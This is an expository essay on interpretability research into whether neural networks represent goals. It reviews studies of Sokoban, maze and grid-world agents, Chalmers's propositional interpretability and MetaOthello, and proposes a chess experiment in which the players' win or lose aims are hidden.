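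A short calculation shows why a network also gains nothing by storing an unchanging goal separately. Suppose it did add a fixed "play to win" vector g to its activations h, and the next layer multiplies by a matrix W and adds a constant b. Then

W(h + g) + b = Wh + (Wg + b)

Because g never changes, the last bracket is a constant. A network with no goal vector and a different constant computes the same function, so the two have the same loss.

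Value estimates and look-ahead vary, but they are only indirect evidence about the goal, since a player with a different aim would need them too. For example, a player trying to lose also benefits from knowing who is winning, and has to look ahead to find moves that force the opponent to win.

### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have made more progress in settings where the goal, or at least its location, varies. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, a player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a marked target square, and the targets are in different places in each level. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

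Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned Sokoban from rewards rather than by imitating an expert. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The probes were far more accurate than probes on the raw board, and the decoded plan improved when the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting.

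Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the activations to make the network plan the long route. In the final layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the player's path and 80.6% of the time for a box's path. Random directions of similar size worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined a similar network and found that its plan could be read without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board, and 59 of them record planned movements. Erasing what these 59 had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the planning channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the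 difference.

The network's weights show how it builds a plan. It extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and remove it if it leads to a dead end. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimiser, a term Hubinger and others introduced in 2019 for a learned system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. They also found that its internal preferences differ slightly from its training reward. The reward deducted 0.1 for every step, but the planning channels do not record a route's length. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

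This is much more detailed evidence of planning toward a goal than anyone has for a chess network. But only part of the goal is in the activations. The input shows where the targets are, and a few channels track them. The rule that boxes belong on targets is the same in every level, and it seems to be built into the weights that start routes at the targets. Neither study replaced that rule with another, such as keeping boxes away from targets. Bush and colleagues changed only the route, since they counted an intervention as successful only if the network still solved the level.

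Similarly, a chess clone has to represent the enemy king's position because it varies, but it may not have to represent the aim of checkmating that king, which never changes.

### Moving the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, came closer to changing a network's destination. Langosco and others had trained the network by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went toward the corner.

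Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 in a middle layer, that track the cheese's location. They replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze and checked the network's most likely move at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. That move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one activation out of 32,768 often drew the network to the matching part of the maze. But these edits gave only partial control, as some places were hard to steer the network toward, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels.

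Mini and colleagues describe these channels as goal representations that can be retargeted. But the edits may have changed only where the network represents the cheese as being, in which case it would head to the wrong place while its goal of reaching the cheese stayed the same.

Another of their experiments fits this reading. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, and it often behaved as if there were none. Adding the vector made no difference, although strengthening a desire for cheese might be expected to have some effect.

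A vector for the top-right corner seems more likely to change the network's goal. Adding it made the network more likely to go to the corner, though subtracting it did not make the network less likely to go there. When Mini and colleagues added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, they got both effects. This network had learned to head for two different things, so the vectors could shift the balance between them. A network that imitates ordinary chess players is trained only on players pursuing a single goal.

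### A goal written in the prompt

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. Language models first learn by predicting text, which is a kind of imitation, but the researchers did not train this one to copy an expert navigator. They gave it a text map of a grid with the goal marked "G" and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

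A nonlinear probe reconstructed the map from the model's activations with about 70% accuracy, and placed the goal within two squares of its true location on average. Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next moves. The decoder predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time from activations taken after the model had reasoned about the problem, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time from activations taken before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

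The prompt marks the goal's location, so decoding it is much like decoding where a piece stands on a chessboard. Such decoding shows that the model has encoded the map, but it does not show what makes the model go to the goal.

The decoded maps are more useful for interpreting mistakes. Arghal and colleagues found that about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were optimal on the map they had decoded from the model. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore come from an inaccurate picture of the grid. A similar comparison could help interpret the mistakes of chess clones that read game records and sometimes lose track of a piece.

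The causal results were weaker. Arghal and colleagues copied in the model's activations from a grid where they had moved the agent or the goal. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, but that replaces so much of the computation that we learn little about where the goal is stored.

Habits from training may have influenced the model even though the prompt stated the goal. When the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

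| Network | Learned by imitating an expert at the task? | Was the goal in the input? | What changing the activations did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | No, by reinforcement learning | Yes, visible target squares | Changed the route to the same targets |
| Maze | No, by reinforcement learning | Yes, visible cheese | Partly changed the destination |
| Grid world | No, a language model following instructions | Yes, stated in the prompt and marked on the map | Changed the move only when applied to all layers |

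These results show that a network can store a destination and a plan, and that researchers can find and edit both. They leave open whether imitation would produce either one, because none of these networks had to work out an expert's aim from the expert's moves.

### The case against looking for goals

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that looking for a goal inside a network is a mistake, because there may be no objective fact about which goal a system has. One difficulty is deciding how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In chess, a player who wants to win and one who wants to win quickly make the same moves in many positions, so a researcher has to decide which goal to test for.

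Different mechanisms can also realise the same goal, so two networks might both head for cheese without sharing any internal feature that a probe could learn to recognise. The paper also cites a study by El-Gaby and others, which found that brain activity in mice tracked their progress through a task. The paper interprets this to mean that the mice could reach the goal without representing it explicitly. A chess network might similarly track how close a player is to winning without representing winning as the aim.

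The paper supports its argument with an experiment on up to 1,000 small linear networks. Each network learned one of two tasks, both of which were to separate two clouds of artificial data points. The researchers then tested whether a second classifier could identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights. Linear and nonlinear classifiers both did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that goals are not directly encoded, and that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable because each goal can be realised in so many ways.

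The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The probes in Sokoban and chess read activations, which show what a network computes for a particular input, rather than raw weights. Weights are hard to compare across networks because two networks can behave identically and have very different weights. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does, and ten hidden units allow over 3.6 million orderings.

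*Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) reports that Unterthiner and others predicted some properties of networks from statistics of their weights alone. But its own results suggest that the similarity of two networks' weights is a poor guide to how similarly they play a game.

The tasks are also a poor model of goals, because sorting points into two groups takes one decision and doesn't involve choosing between ways of reaching an outcome. The failure is odd even for this simple task. The weights of a single-layer linear classifier directly describe the line between the two groups, so two tasks that need clearly different lines should be easy to tell apart. Perhaps similar lines solved both tasks, or extra layers hid the difference, but either explanation has little to do with goals.

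The argument about multiple mechanisms is stronger than the experiment, and it gives good reason to doubt that a goal detector trained on one kind of network would work on all others. But researchers could still find how one particular network pursues a goal. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main planning mechanisms in four more Sokoban networks they trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism may not vary much when the design and training stay the same.

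### Goals as something to measure

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that researchers need methods that identify a system's attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, as well as what those attitudes are about. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or be trying to cause one. The maze experiments have the same ambiguity, since an edit that moves the cheese in the network's activations could be changing a belief or a goal.

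The long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. In Chalmers's chess example, the log begins with the goal "I win this game of chess", then records a judgment, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win. The system then adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it.

Current methods are far from producing such a log. Chalmers notes that probing works for belief-like states but does not obviously extend to goals, because researchers would need independent information about what the system's goals are. In a chess clone, a probe could look for a value estimate, which is the best candidate for the judgment in the log. The goal, on the log's first line, would be the same in every game.

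Chalmers distinguishes two ways of working out what an internal state represents: from the information it carries, which a probe measures, and from how the system uses it. Goals depend mainly on use. Roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring it about, provided its beliefs are true. By this standard, only interventions can identify an internal state as a goal.

Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. The wish to win every game would be a standing goal. This partly justifies looking for goals in the weights, but doing so requires a better method than giving the weights to a classifier as a list of numbers.

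Chalmers argues that a system can have goals in this sense without having a mind, and gives the example of a thermostat, which aims at a temperature. He adds that the system doesn't need to be built around separate goals and beliefs to have them. A chess clone could therefore have the goal of winning in Chalmers's sense even if it had no single internal state that someone could switch. This standard is easier to meet, but meeting it would not tell us whether anyone could redirect the clone's skill toward losing.

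### Two sets of rules in one network

A better test needs a network that learns only from moves, in games where something hidden varies and affects which moves come next. The closest existing example is *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), which trained networks on unlabeled lists of moves from two versions of Othello. A move flips all the trapped discs in a line in the usual version, but only the two at the ends in the other. The same opening moves are often legal in both versions but can lead to different boards.

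The network mostly used one representation of the board for both games. Directions from probes trained on one game could edit the network's board in the other almost as well as directions from probes trained on that other game. The network also represented an estimate of which game was being played, which a probe could read with about 90% accuracy from the fifth of the eight layers onward. Probes on earlier layers did no better than a simple prediction from the moves.

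Chawla and colleagues traced the estimate to three components in the fourth and fifth layers and tried to switch it. They used openings legal in both games and looked at next moves legal in only one. Without steering, 48% of the probability on those moves went to those legal in the usual game. Steering the three components toward the usual game raised this to 68%, and steering them toward the other version lowered it to 1%. Steering a different attention head from the same layer made no difference.

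This is close to the kind of result that would support the goal claim. The network was not given the hidden variable, inferring it helped predict moves, and the researchers could change the network's moves by changing its estimate of the variable. But the games consisted of random legal moves, so no player was trying to achieve anything. The switch changes which rules the network applies, and the result does not show that a network would store an aim in the same way.

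### An experiment with two aims

Losing chess seems a natural second game for such an experiment. In the usual version, players must capture whenever they can, and the winner is the first to lose all their pieces. But a network could tell the games apart from the rules alone, as in Othello. Horde has the same problem, and the clone that played it had never seen an expert pursue its new objective. It would be better to keep the ordinary rules and change only what the expert wants:

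1. Before each game, researchers randomly assign each side an aim, either to give checkmate or to be checkmated, and a level of skill. An engine that knows both aims plays the moves.
2. A network like Chess-GPT learns to predict the next move from the earlier ones. The records leave out the aims, the skill levels and the result.
3. Researchers train a probe to read a player's aim, and compare it with a probe that sees only the board and the earlier moves.
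4. They change the aim inside the network in the middle of a game and let it play on.

Here, inferring the player's aim does lower the network's loss. Suppose players who want to win make a certain move 80% of the time, players who want to lose make it 5% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. A network that doesn't distinguish them gives the move a probability of 42.5%, for a loss of about 0.86 when the player makes it. A network that has inferred that the player wants to win gives it 80%, for a loss of about 0.22. Earlier moves can be strong evidence of the aim. If players who want to lose give away their queen at 40% of opportunities and the others do so at 1%, a single giveaway raises the probability that the player wants to lose from 50% to about 98%.

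However, the players' aims should not become obvious too quickly. Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on ordinary Othello and a version so different that almost no games stayed ambiguous past the tenth move. That network settled on one game early and largely stopped tracking the other board. Steering worked in its second and third layers but not in its fifth. A chess network might do something similar if the players who were trying to lose gave away pieces from the first move, so researchers would have to search every layer.

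The opponent in the fourth step should also be trying to lose. Otherwise, a network could lose just by playing badly. Against such an opponent, it has to force the other side to give checkmate, which takes skill. Changing the aim should also leave the network's estimate of the player's skill unchanged.

Success would still have two possible explanations. The network might use the same chess knowledge for both aims, or it might have learned two separate sets of habits and a switch between them. Researchers could test this by removing one type of position, such as rook endgames, from the training games of players trying to lose, while keeping it in the games of players trying to win. They could then switch the network's aim to losing in a rook endgame. If it forced its opponent to checkmate it, it would be applying what it had learned from players trying to win to the opposite aim.
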